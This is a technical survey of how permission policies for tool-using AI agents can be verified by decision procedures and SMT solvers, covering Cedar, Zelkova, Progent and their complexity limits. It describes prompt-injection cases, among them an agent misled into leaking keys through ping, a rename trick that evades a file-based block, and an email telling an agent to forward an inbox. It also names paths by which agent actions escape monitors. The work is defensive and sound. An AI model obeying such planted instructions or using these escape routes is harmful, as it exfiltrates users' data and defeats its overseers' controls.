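# Decidable verification of permission policies for tool-using AI agents

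## Permission policies, the questions asked of them, and what decidable means

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model proposes a tool call, such as reading a file or sending an email, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then proposes the next call. A permission policy is a finite set of rules that decides, for every possible tool call, whether it may run. Decidable verification of such policies means establishing facts about a policy, before the agent makes its first call, with a program that always finishes with the correct answer. For example, a company may want to know whether an edited policy permits anything the old one did not, or whether an agent could send a payroll file outside the company through a series of steps that are each allowed. Such a program exists for some of these questions, but others have been proved undecidable,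 which means that no such program can exist and the best anyone can do is a cautious check that sometimes rejects a harmless policy.

Most of the results are older than language models and come from database theory, logics for describing classes of things, and research on access control, where the users were people and ordinary programs.

### The agent and its tools

A tool has a name and a list of typed arguments. A refund tool might take an order number and an amount, where the amount has to be a number. A tool call consists of the tool's name and a value for each argument. The model writes the call as structured text, and the surrounding program parses it, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. That result may be a web page or an email from a stranger, so an outsider can put instructions in it for the model to read, which is called prompt injection.

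Take an office agent at a company whose internet domain is example.org. It has four tools, and every argument is a string:

- read_file(path) returns the contents of a file.
- copy_file(from, to) copies one file to a second path.
- send_email(to, attachment) sends a file to an address.
- query_hr(view, key) looks up one record in a view of the personnel database, a view being a stored selection of its rows and columns.

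One of the files, salaries.csv, is confidential, and the requirement is that it never leaves example.org. A policy is meant to enforce this requirement but can fail to do so.

### Permit, forbid and the set A(P)

A first policy for the office agent, in a simplified notation:

```
permit read_file(path)
permit copy_file(from, to)
permit send_email(to, attachment)
permit query_hr(view, key)
    when view == "directory"
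forbid send_email(to, attachment)
    when attachment == "salaries.csv"
    unless to ends with "@example.org"
```

A rule matches a call when it names the tool being called and its conditions hold for the arguments. Two conventions then determine whether the call runs. Under default deny, a call runs only if a permit rule matches it, so this agent could not use a delete_file tool even though no rule forbids it. Under forbid-overrides-permit, one matching forbid rule blocks a call however many permit rules match it. The call send_email("eve@example.net", "salaries.csv") matches both the third permit rule and the forbid rule, so it does not run.

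Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, follows both conventions. *Cedar* (2024) justifies the second on the grounds that a forbid rule can act as a guardrail. For example, a ban on interns creating task lists overrides any broader permission to create them. Amazon Web Services applies the same model to agents in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a service that intercepts an agent's requests at a gateway before they reach a tool. A policy engine with no policies denies every request. One example rule lets a named user issue refunds only below $500, so it tests an argument as well as the tool.

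Other systems differ in ways that affect analysis. *MetaPermit* (2026) uses an ordered list in which earlier rules take precedence. The list can be converted to the unordered form by adding to each rule the condition that no earlier rule matches. *Agentao* (2026) adds a third outcome, asking the user. The safe choice when checking whether something bad can happen is to count "ask" as "permit", because the user may say yes. Systems also handle errors differently. Cedar ignores a rule that fails during evaluation, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), so a forbid rule that fails blocks nothing. The agent monitor in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) instead denies the call whenever any relevant rule fails to evaluate.

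Once the conventions are settled, a policy P has an exact meaning: the set of calls it permits, written A(P). If M(r) is the set of calls that rule r matches, then

A(P) = (union of M(r) over the permit rules) minus (union of M(r) over the forbid rules).

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a language model writes Cedar policies and a verifier checks them, uses the same definition for Cedar requests. Under this definition, the order of the rules doesn't matter. Adding a permit rule never shrinks A(P), and adding a forbid rule never enlarges it. When two policies are merged, the forbid rules of each also apply to requests the other permits, so the merged policy can deny requests that one of them permitted on its own.

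Many rules also depend on facts outside the call, such as the contents of the order database, the time of day or the session history. For instance, a rule may require that an approval came before a transfer. Each element of A(P) is then a call together with the outside facts that the rules can use. The definition stays the same, but A(P) has many more elements.

### Why verify the policy and not the model

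The reference monitor, a component outside the model, applies the policy by checking each call before it runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, compares this arrangement to an operating system, whose kernel must safely handle any request from a hostile program. As in an operating system, every call must pass through the monitor, and the agent must not be able to alter the monitor or the policy.

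The paper argues against relying on the model because attackers have repeatedly got past defences built into models, and because a language model processes trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens. A simpler reason is that nobody has an exact description of which calls a model will propose in every situation, whereas a policy is a short text with a precise meaning, so one can prove theorems about it. Those theorems still hold when the model is replaced.

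So the verifier assumes nothing about the agent. *Agenra* (2026), an authorization language for agents, aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The analysis allows permitted calls to occur at any time and in any order. This is an over-approximation, a simplified model that includes every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur. The verifier may therefore occasionally flag a sequence that no real agent would produce, which seems acceptable when an attacker may be supplying the sequence.

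Sankar and colleagues tested a monitor with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the monitor and none with it. The decision procedure's machine-checked proof guarantees the latter result, so the monitor's effect on task success is more informative. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the monitor only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also explained its refusals. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the policy granted no write access, and success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. A policy can block most attacks and still prevent much legitimate work, so it matters to know what it permits as well as what it blocks.

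Every result about a policy is also subject to the limits of the monitor that enforces it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, including direct network connections and background processes that keep running after the call that started them ends. By its analysis, five of these paths escape every kind of monitor placed above the operating-system kernel. Few monitors have been proved correct. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found twelve with deterministic enforcement but none with a proof that the enforcement was correct; the LEANGUARD proof came some months later. A monitor also cannot check whether the policy expresses what its owner meant.

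### Three questions

Evaluation is the question of whether c ∈ A(P) for a given call c. The monitor has to answer it at every step, so evaluation should be fast. This is easy for rules like those above, because the monitor only has to go through them, test their conditions, and apply the two conventions. It is harder when a policy language allows arbitrary programs as conditions, as AgentSpec (one of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey) does, because a badly written condition may never return.

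A policy P subsumes a policy P' when P permits every call that P' permits, that is, when A(P') ⊆ A(P). Subsumption can be used to check an edit to a policy. Suppose an administrator retypes the forbid rule and writes "example.org" where the old rule had "@example.org". The missing "@" is easy to overlook, but the address eve@notexample.org ends with "example.org", so the new policy lets salaries.csv go there and the old one did not. The old policy therefore does not subsume the new one. The call send_email("eve@notexample.org", "salaries.csv") is a witness, which is a concrete call or sequence of calls that shows that a property fails.

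Subsumption can be used to check requirements as well as edits, because a requirement can itself be written as a policy. Vatsa and colleagues use ceilings, which bound what the finished policy may permit, and floors, which list what it must permit. Both are checked by testing subsumption. Such checks are useful because when a language model wrote policies directly from a description, only 132 of 200 permitted exactly the same requests as the reference policy. The number rose to 178 when corrections were guided by the verifier's witnesses and a reviewer had approved the target beforehand.

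Reachability concerns sequences. Let a state record which files exist, what they contain and what has gone out by email. Each call moves the system from one state to another. A bad state is reachable under P when there are calls c₁, …, cₙ, each permitted by P at the moment it comes, that lead from the starting state to the bad one. Here a state is bad if the contents of salaries.csv have gone to an address outside example.org. The first policy above fails after two calls:

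```
copy_file("salaries.csv", "notes.txt")
send_email("eve@example.net", "notes.txt")
```

Both calls pass evaluation. The forbid rule matches a file name, and the data now has another name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and then run ping, a harmless-looking network command that needed no human approval. The keys were inside the address that ping had to look up, so the lookup sent them out.

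If P subsumes P', then P permits every sequence that P' permits, so a proof that P cannot reach a bad state also covers P'. An organisation that has verified a policy can therefore tighten it without repeating the reachability analysis, provided it checks each time that the verified policy subsumes the new one.

### Why tests cannot settle the second and third questions

Unlike evaluation, which concerns one call, subsumption concerns every possible call, and there are infinitely many because a path or an address can be any string. No finite test suite can therefore establish subsumption in general. If a policy P blocks some untested call only because no rule permits it, adding a rule that permits exactly that call produces a new policy that agrees with P on every test, yet P does not subsume it. Limiting the length of strings makes the set of calls finite but still far too large to test,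 since there are about 3 × 10¹⁴¹ paths of exactly 100 lowercase letters.

Reachability adds another infinite set of cases to check, because a sequence can have any length and copy_file can keep creating files under new names. Testing can prove that the policy is unsafe if a run leaks the file, but it can't prove that the policy is safe, because even a thousand runs without a leak cover only a thousand sequences.

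### Decidable, undecidable, sound, complete

A question is decidable if some program halts with the correct yes or no on every input. A question about infinitely many calls can still be decidable. Suppose every rule only tests whether an argument equals some fixed string, and two policies mention ten such strings between them. Replacing one string outside the ten with another never changes either policy's decision, so a single stand-in can represent them all. Since send_email takes two arguments, a program can decide whether one policy subsumes the other by checking 11 × 11 = 121 cases. Many decidability proofs similarly show that if a witness exists, there is one below a size that a program can compute in advance.

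Without such a bound, a program may be able to confirm that a witness exists but not that none does. It can go through all calls in order of length, evaluate each under both policies, and stop at the first one that P' permits and P does not. This search finds a witness if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever without ever showing that there is none. The same is true of reachability when the program can compute what each tool does.

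A question is undecidable when no program can answer it correctly on every input, however good the engineering. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually halts. A tool that runs arbitrary code brings this problem into policy analysis. Individual cases of an undecidable question can still be easy to answer. For example, an agent whose policy has no permit rules will leak nothing, whatever its tools could do.

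A check is sound if it never declares an unsafe policy safe, and complete if it never rejects a safe one. Neither property is enough on its own, since a check that rejects every policy is sound and a check that accepts every policy is complete. A check that is sound, complete and certain to halt would decide the question, so when a question is undecidable, every check must lack at least one of these properties. In security work, it is usually completeness that is missing.

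For the office agent, a sound check might reject any policy that permits both copying salaries.csv and sending any attachment outside the company. This check catches the two-call leak above. It also rejects a policy under which the only permitted copy is from salaries.csv to backup.csv and the only file that may go outside is brochure.pdf, although nothing can leak under that policy. The policy's owner then has to rewrite it or find a more precise check.

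### What an answer costs

A decidable question may still take too long to answer in practice. Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length n of the input.

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.
- NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time.
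- coNP contains the problems for which every no answer has such a certificate.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that a program can solve in time 2 raised to a polynomial in n.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow illustrates NP with the problem of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. A proposed list is quick to check, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying all the groups. Subsumption, the question of whether one policy permits every call that another permits, is often in coNP, because a single call that only the second policy permits is enough to prove that the answer is no.

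A problem is complete for a class when it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one in "complete check". A short translation shows that comparing policies is at least as hard as any problem in coNP, even without strings or numbers. Suppose a tool has n true-or-false arguments, P' permits a call exactly when a given Boolean formula over those arguments is true, and P has no rules. Then P subsumes P' only if no assignment of values makes the formula true, and recognising such formulas is coNP-complete. These are worst-case results. Fortnow points out that the classes P and NP could differ while solvers still work well on the instances people care about.

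The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the sharper conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is now the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a list of conditions, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, is just exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported by it, though Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that they may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers many of them in slightly weaker form from a 1990 conjecture. Completeness results for the five classes still hold, and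 P versus NP remains open.

Database theory distinguishes two measures of complexity. Combined complexity counts both the rules and the data as input, while data complexity holds the rules fixed and lets only the data grow. For example, a rule might permit a call if the personnel database contains k employees who have all worked with each other. With k fixed at three and 1,000 employees, a program has about 166 million triples to try, and the work grows as the cube of the number of employees, so the data complexity is polynomial. If k is part of the input, the problem is the same as in Fortnow's example about friends, and it is NP-complete. A monitor evaluates one policy thousands of times against changing data, so data complexity is the better guide to its running time. Subsumption takes the policies themselves as input, so no part of the rules stays fixed.

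## Checking with a solver whether one policy permits more than another

An edited policy P' permits too much if it allows even one call that the old policy P blocked. One can search for such a call by translating both policies into logical formulas and giving them to an SMT solver. SMT solvers, such as the widely used Z3 and cvc5, look for values that satisfy a formula over numbers, strings and other data types. The solver can return such a call if one exists, and can often prove that none does, even though there are infinitely many calls to rule out.

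### From two policies to one formula

Let x stand for an unknown call. Every rule has a condition that is true for exactly the calls the rule matches. If p₁, …, pₘ are the conditions of P's permit rules and f₁, …, fₖ those of its forbid rules, then the formula

φ_P(x) = (p₁(x) or … or pₘ(x)) and not (f₁(x) or … or fₖ(x))

is true exactly when x ∈ A(P). The same translation turns P' into φ_P'. A call that P' permits and P blocks is then a solution of

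D(x) = φ_P'(x) and not φ_P(x).

If D is unsatisfiable, meaning that no values make it true, then P subsumes P'. If the solver finds values that make D true, those values are a witness.

Suppose P lets the office agent email anyone at example.org except the chief executive:

```
permit send_email(to, attachment)
    when to ends with "@example.org"
forbid send_email(to, attachment)
    when to == "ceo@example.org"
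```

An administrator replaces it with P', which names two recipients:

```
permit send_email(to, attachment)
    when to in ["alice@example.org", "ceo@example.org"]
```

P' looks stricter, since two addresses replace a whole domain. To check it, write E for "the address ends with @example.org", A for "the address is alice@example.org" and C for "the address is ceo@example.org". Then φ_P is (E and not C), φ_P' is (A or C), and D simplifies to

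(A or C) and (not E or C).

The solver's Boolean search assigns true or false to E, A and C, and its string procedure checks whether any string fits the assignment. If A is true and C is false, the second bracket holds only if E is false. No address can be alice@example.org without ending in @example.org, so the string procedure rejects this assignment. If C is true, both brackets hold, and the address ceo@example.org fits. The attachment can be anything, so one witness is send_email("ceo@example.org", "brochure.pdf"). The administrator had lost the forbid rule when replacing the permit rule.

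Deleting the chief executive's address from the list repairs P'. D becomes A and (not E or C), which no address satisfies, because alice@example.org ends with @example.org and is not ceo@example.org. So P subsumes the repaired policy. Running the check again with the policies swapped gives a witness that only P permits, such as an email to bob@example.org, so the repaired policy is strictly narrower than P.

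A proof about formulas applies to the policies only if the policies were translated into formulas correctly. In JSON Schema, for instance, a pattern may match anywhere inside a string unless it contains anchors. A translation that requires the whole string to match would describe a stricter policy than the one the monitor enforces. AWS has proved that its translation of Cedar policies is correct.

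### Conflicts and rules that never take effect

Two other common policy checks use the same satisfiability test. A permit rule with condition p conflicts with a forbid rule with condition f when some call matches both, that is, when (p and f) is satisfiable. P above contains a deliberate conflict, because an exception to a general permission always overlaps with that permission. A conflict is therefore a reason to review the two rules, but not necessarily an error.

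A permit rule never takes effect when every call it matches is either blocked anyway or permitted by another rule. For rule pᵢ this means that the formula

pᵢ and not (any other permit condition) and not (any forbid condition)

is unsatisfiable. If someone adds a rule to P that permits email to alice@example.org, the test shows at once that the new rule changes nothing. For a forbid rule fⱼ, the corresponding formula is fⱼ and (some permit condition) and not (any other forbid condition). A rule forbidding email to eve@example.net has no effect in P, since no permit rule reaches that address.

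Deleting that rule may still be unwise, because it will have an effect as soon as someone permits email to outside addresses. If two rules are identical, each is ineffective while the other is present, so a program that deletes every ineffective rule in one pass would delete both.

### What each kind of condition costs

The translation is short and mechanical, so the amount of computation a subsumption check needs depends almost entirely on which conditions the policy language allows. The table lists these conditions by type and assumes that conditions of every type can be combined with "and", "or" and "not".

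| Type of condition | Example | Deciding subsumption |
|---|---|---|
| Booleans, fixed strings, finite lists | to in ["a@example.org", "b@example.org"] | coNP-complete |
| Linear arithmetic | amount + fee < 500 | coNP-complete |
| Wildcards and ordinary regular expressions | path matches reports/\*.pdf | PSPACE-complete |
| String equations together with regular expressions | path == "home/" + user + "/" + file, and file matches \*.pdf | PSPACE-complete |
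| String equations with comparisons between lengths | the same, and length(user) == length(file) | open |
| Patterns with backreferences | to matches (.+)@\1\.org | undecidable |

Linear arithmetic covers sums and multiplication by constants. It is no harder than Boolean logic in this classification because a solvable set of linear conditions always has a solution with reasonably few digits, which a program can check quickly. No program can always handle conditions that multiply two unknown integers. Such a program could decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has integer solutions, which is Hilbert's tenth problem and is undecidable.

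For regular expressions, the standard method uses finite automata, simple machines that read a string one character at a time and store only their current state, which is one of finitely many. To find a string that matches pattern R' but not pattern R, a program builds an automaton for each, makes the one for R deterministic, swaps its accepting and rejecting states, and runs the two side by side. Such a string exists exactly when both automata can reach accepting states on the same input. The slow step is making the automaton for R deterministic, because this can greatly increase the number of states. For the pattern "the twentieth character from the end is a", the deterministic automaton needs 2²⁰ states, about a million, to track which of the last twenty characters were a. No known method avoids this kind of difficulty entirely. *Analyzing Catastrophic Backtracking Behavior in Practical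 Regular Expression Matching* (2014) repeats the known result that even deciding whether a single regular expression matches every string is PSPACE-complete, and that is the special case in which the new policy permits everything.

String equations arise when a rule relates parts of different arguments, for example when a user may read only files in a folder named after that user. Gennadiĭ Makanin proved in 1977 that a program can decide whether such an equation has a solution, and Klaus Schulz extended the result to variables restricted by regular expressions, according to *Quadratic word equations with regular constraints and the exponent of periodicity* (2025). Wojciech Plandowski later showed that polynomial memory is enough to decide equations without these restrictions, a result that *Finding All Solutions of Equations in Free Groups and Monoids with Involution* (2014) builds on. Polynomial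 memory is also enough when regular expressions restrict the variables.

Nobody knows whether the problem stays decidable when conditions may also compare the lengths of the unknown strings. Ciobanu, Gray and Levine (2026), in *The Diophantine Problem with constraints in some free-by-cyclic groups*, still called this "a major open question" in October 2026. They add that a proof of undecidability would give a new solution to Hilbert's tenth problem. The gap affects only some policies that restrict length. A limit such as "at most 64 characters" can be written as a regular expression, so Schulz's result covers it. Length comparisons are also decidable without equations, because the possible lengths of strings matching a regular expression follow a repeating pattern that linear arithmetic can describe. The open case combines an equation with a relation between the lengths of unbounded strings,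 such as |x| = |y|.

Other additions to string equations have known answers:

- Transducers, which rewrite one string into another as URL encoding does, make the problem undecidable in combination with equations and lengths. Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, in *Chain-Free String Constraints*, prove this combination decidable again when the conditions do not link variables in certain circular ways.
- Conditions about matched nesting, such as balanced brackets, also make string equations undecidable, by a result in *Visibly Pushdown Languages in Groups* (2026).
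- "The message does not contain the key", where both are unknown strings, was a long-open case. Havlena, Hečko and colleagues proved it decidable in *Negated String Containment is Decidable* (2025), for strings restricted by regular expressions. If the key is a fixed string, the condition is just another regular expression.

A backreference requires a later part of a string to repeat an earlier part, so the pattern (.+)@\1\.org matches alice@alice.org but not alice@bob.org. According to *Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (2019), matching a string against such a pattern is NP-complete, and whether one pattern matches everything another matches is undecidable. The standard libraries of Java, Perl, Python and .NET accept backreferences. If a policy language uses one of these libraries for its patterns, comparing its policies becomes undecidable, even if nobody meant the language to be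 that expressive. *Towards Efficient Matching of Regexes with Backreferences using Register Set Automata* (2022) offers a way to compare some of these patterns by translating them into automata that can store characters.

### Zelkova: the check on Amazon's cloud policies

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that Amazon Web Services was already using to run subsumption checks millions of times a day. The policies specify which user may perform which action on which stored resource, with conditions on details such as the network address. They follow default deny and forbid-overrides-permit, so the translation given above applies.

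In the Zelkova paper's worked example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova proves that Y permits everything X permits. But Y also permits much more, including letting anyone on the internet read the class roster. Checking only that students cannot read the answers would miss this.

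Absent values cause less obvious mistakes. One of Amazon's condition operators can express "if the request names a source, the source is mytopic", and a request that names no source satisfies this condition. A message queue protected only by this condition is therefore open to the public. Optional tool arguments cause the same problem in agent policies, so the translation needs a separate Boolean for each optional argument to record whether it is present.

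Wildcards make the problem Zelkova solves PSPACE-complete, but checking real policies is much easier than the worst case. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. Z3 was the fastest on about 96% of two million checks, and CVC4, another general solver, was the fastest on nearly all the rest. Amazon's automaton-based extension of Z3 was the fastest on only 525 checks, but the other two solvers often never finished on those.

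In an example from Backes and colleagues, neither general solver could determine whether any string matches ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b, where \* stands for any characters. No such string exists, because the first pattern requires an a followed by four b's and the second requires only three. The solvers failed because they treated the patterns as string equations, which made the problem harder than necessary. Solvers have since improved. By 2020, Z3 had a new default method for regular expressions, designed with cloud security in mind, according to PLClub (2020), a programming-languages discussion group at the University of Pennsylvania. The method computes what remains of a pattern after each character is matched, so it builds only the automaton states it needs.

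### When the solver has no answer

A solver can run out of time on a decidable question, and every solver must fail to answer some instances of an undecidable one. In either case Zelkova returns "unknown", as it also does when a policy uses a construct it does not support. A cautious system treats "unknown" like a witness and rejects the change or sends it to a person, because the new policy might permit more. The check remains sound but is incomplete, since it can flag a new policy that permits nothing more than the old one.

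Some solvers, such as HAMPI and Kaluza, avoid the difficulty by considering only strings up to a fixed length. *The Power of Regular Constraint Propagation* (2025) describes how they translate each string into a fixed number of bits. Such a search can miss a witness longer than the limit, so finding none does not prove that none exists. But if the monitor refuses any call with an argument over the limit, the set of possible calls is finite, and every question in the table above becomes decidable, including those about backreferences. A limit of 256 bytes means 2,048 unknown bits per argument. Solvers routinely handle simple formulas of this size, but it may still be too many bits for difficult conditions.

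Another option is to hide a difficult condition from the solver by replacing each occurrence with a new Boolean variable, using the same variable wherever the condition is applied to the same argument. If D is unsatisfiable even when these variables can take either value, the original D is unsatisfiable too. For example, if P and the repaired P' both contain a forbid rule with the same backreference pattern, the solver can still prove subsumption without interpreting the pattern. If the solver reports a solution instead, the monitor can evaluate the proposed call under both policies to check whether it is a real witness. If it is not, the result is "unknown".

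### Progent: checking a policy that changes during a run

Cloud administrators edit a policy occasionally, but *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the check to a policy that may change after every tool call. A language model writes an initial policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. These updates keep permissions close to what the task needs, but an attacker may have written the text that prompts one.

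A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and has a condition on the arguments, a priority and a fallback. Conditions can use "and", "or" and "not", the comparisons <, ≤ and ==, membership in a list, pattern matching, and an array's elements and length. Rules with higher priority apply first, forbid rules come before allow rules of equal priority, and calls that match no rule are denied. When a call is blocked, the fallback stops the agent, consults the user or returns an error message. Progent uses the Z3 solver to check whether the conditions of two rules for the same tool overlap, and warns the policy's author if they do.

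In the running example, a user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice requests. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes permissions to read email, look up Slack details and post there. This update is an expansion, so it needs approval. Once the agent has found Alice's Slack name, the model restricts posting to her, and this narrower policy takes effect automatically. One of the emails then contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If this instruction leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver detects another expansion and the approver can refuse it.

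Shi and colleagues define an expansion as an update after which the policy allows a strictly larger set of calls. They call any other update a narrowing, and take it to mean that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. These definitions overlook updates that add some calls and remove others. The unrepaired P' did both, adding the chief executive and dropping Bob. Such updates must count as expansions for Progent's guarantee to hold. The test on D counts them as expansions, because a single added call makes D satisfiable.

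Monotonic confinement guarantees that the set of calls the agent can make never grows without approval. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P permits, and let Pₖ be the last approved policy, or the initial policy if there has been no approval. Every later update took effect automatically, so the solver had proved A(Pᵢ₊₁) ⊆ A(Pᵢ) for each one. By induction, A(Pₙ) ⊆ A(Pₖ) for the current policy Pₙ, and the monitor runs only calls in A(Pₙ). The proof holds regardless of which model writes the updates. It does not show that Pₖ was a sensible policy, and because it covers only the set of permitted calls, a harmful sequence of calls that Pₖ already allowed may remain possible.

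Shi and colleagues state that the check is decidable, and most of the rule language supports this. It has no arithmetic beyond comparisons and no way to join strings, and its length operator applies to arrays, so the open problem about string equations does not arise. Pattern matching is the exception. With ordinary regular expressions, the check is PSPACE-complete and therefore decidable. But Progent stores its rules as JSON Schema and evaluates them with a Python library, and Python's patterns allow backreferences. The check is therefore decidable for the language as implemented only if Progent rejects patterns with backreferences or treats them as "unknown". A model writing rules about recipients and file names will probably seldom need backreferences.

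Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In both experiments the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing. These figures therefore measure how well the model wrote policies and the monitor enforced them, and provide no evidence about monotonic confinement.

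A comparison of four approver settings on AgentDojo is more informative about the check itself:

- With updates disabled, the initial policy stayed in force throughout. Attacks succeeded less often than with no defence but more often than in the other settings.
- When the approver accepted every expansion, the rate was 1.0%, and the agents completed more tasks than with updates disabled.
- When the approver refused every expansion, the rate was slightly lower still, the best result without human involvement.
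- When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. The reviewer, by assumption, never granted unrestricted use of a sensitive tool such as send_money and never approved a malicious recipient.

Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval, which suggests that a human reviewer would have little to do. Shi and colleagues do not link this figure to a particular approver setting, and it may vary between settings because a model can repeat a proposal that was refused. An update that leaves the policy unchanged also counts as a narrowing, which may lower the percentage.

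Attackers who know about Progent can tell its policy writer to permit the tool they need. Three attacks of this type raised the attack success rate only marginally, even when every expansion of the policy was accepted. Progent can't stop an attack that needs only permitted calls, such as a planted review that steers the agent to one of several legitimate hotels. Shi and colleagues excluded two tasks of this kind from their AgentDojo results.

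### Several policies at once

An agent working in a company's cloud account may be subject to its own policy, the policy attached to the data it reads and a policy for the whole organisation. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that analysing each policy separately and combining the answers gives wrong results for Amazon's cloud.

In their example, a role named Ace in account 111 tries to read from a storage bucket in account 222. If Ace's own policy permits the read and the bucket has no policy, Amazon's system denies the request. If the bucket also has a policy that grants access to account 111 without mentioning Ace, the system allows the request, because account 111 may pass its access on to its own roles. In both cases, the separate analyses find that Ace's policy permits the request and that the bucket's policy doesn't permit it for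 Ace, so no rule for combining these two answers can give the correct result in both cases.

The remedy is to evaluate the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for account 111. If no policy explicitly denies the request, the system allows it when

Ace's policy permits it and (the bucket's policy permits it for Ace or for account 111).

This is still a formula over the same unknowns, so a solver can check it as before. Barnett and colleagues built IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, which composes Zelkova's formulas in this way, including for longer chains of delegation. Its decisions matched those of Amazon's actual authorization code on all of about 1,500 test cases, chosen to cover the ways policies of different types can combine. The tests also revealed two omissions in Amazon's documentation. The more complex formulas take little extra time to check, and 99% of a million requests took at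 most 349 milliseconds.

### Policies that are not finished

All these checks compare finished policies, but administrators often want assurance while some decisions are still pending. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) calls a property robust if it holds no matter how those decisions turn out or what rules someone adds later.

For policies made of permit and forbid rules, the solver can already establish the most useful property of this type. Let B(x) describe the calls that must never run. They stay blocked under every future addition exactly when

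B(x) and not (f₁(x) or … or fₖ(x))

is unsatisfiable. A call that matches a forbid rule stays blocked whatever else is added, while a call blocked only by default needs just one new permit rule to get through. A pending choice from a fixed list is also easy to include. If the administrator has yet to choose between two mail servers, the server becomes one more unknown in the formula, and an unsatisfiable result covers both choices. Gheorghiu writes that existing tools must go through the alternatives one by one, which seems too pessimistic for cases like this.

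His method does help with policies whose rules derive facts from other facts. In a conference system, for example, a rule may derive a conflict of interest when the chair has submitted a paper. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol have all submitted papers and one of them will become chair. The policy can represent the pending appointment as a rule that a statement is true if it follows from each of the three possible appointments. To prove that there will be a conflict, a program assumes that Alice is chair and derives the conflict, then does the same for Bob and for Carol. In this framework, adding rules never invalidates an earlier proof.

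Added rules cannot cancel a derivation, so Gheorghiu defines "this must never be permitted" to mean that permitting it would make the policy inconsistent. Every statement would then be derivable, and the policy would no longer distinguish what is permitted from what is not. Proving a prohibition does not stop anyone from adding the forbidden permission, so someone has to check the policy for inconsistency after each addition.

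Under Gheorghiu's main theorem, a property is robust exactly when a proof search in a small logic-programming language can succeed. He describes the procedure as decidable, but the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists when the property holds. The search may run forever when the property fails, and he gives no argument that it halts, no bound on its running time and no implementation.

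## Cedar: a policy language restricted so that analysis always gives an answer

A solver may return "unknown" when a policy language allows conditions that are too hard for the solver to decide. Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, avoids this by restricting what a rule can express. Every Cedar rule translates into a formula from a class that has a terminating decision procedure, so it is always decidable whether one Cedar policy permits more than another. The restrictions also exclude some ordinary requirements, especially those that depend on what an agent did earlier, unless other software keeps a record of those actions.

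### Entities, schema and rules

A Cedar request has four parts: a principal (who or what is making the request), an action, a resource, and a context record for other facts. Principals and resources are entities, which are named objects with attributes. Entities can belong to other entities, as a file belongs to a folder. To get a decision, an application gives Cedar the request and data about the entities involved.

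A schema declares the entity types, their attributes, which types can belong to which, and what each action accepts. For the office agent's email tool, it could look like this:

```
entity Agent;
entity Folder in [Folder];
entity File in [Folder];
action send_email appliesTo {
    principal: [Agent],
    resource: [File],
    context: { to: String }
};
```

The attachment is now an entity instead of a string, so rules can refer to the folders that contain it. The following policy P lets the agent email any file to recipients within the company and public files to anyone. Its last rule stops the agent from emailing confidential files outside the company.

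```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
    when { context.to like "*@example.org" };
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email",
        resource in Folder::"public");
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email",
        resource in Folder::"confidential")
    unless { context.to like "*@example.org" };
```

The operator `like` compares a string with a pattern in which * stands for any characters. The operator `in` is true when the folder contains the file at any depth.

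Before a policy goes into use, Cedar's validator can check the types in every rule against the schema. It rejects any rule that reads an undeclared attribute, or that reads an optional attribute without first testing that it is present. Every rule that passes can be translated into a well-typed formula.

### What the language leaves out

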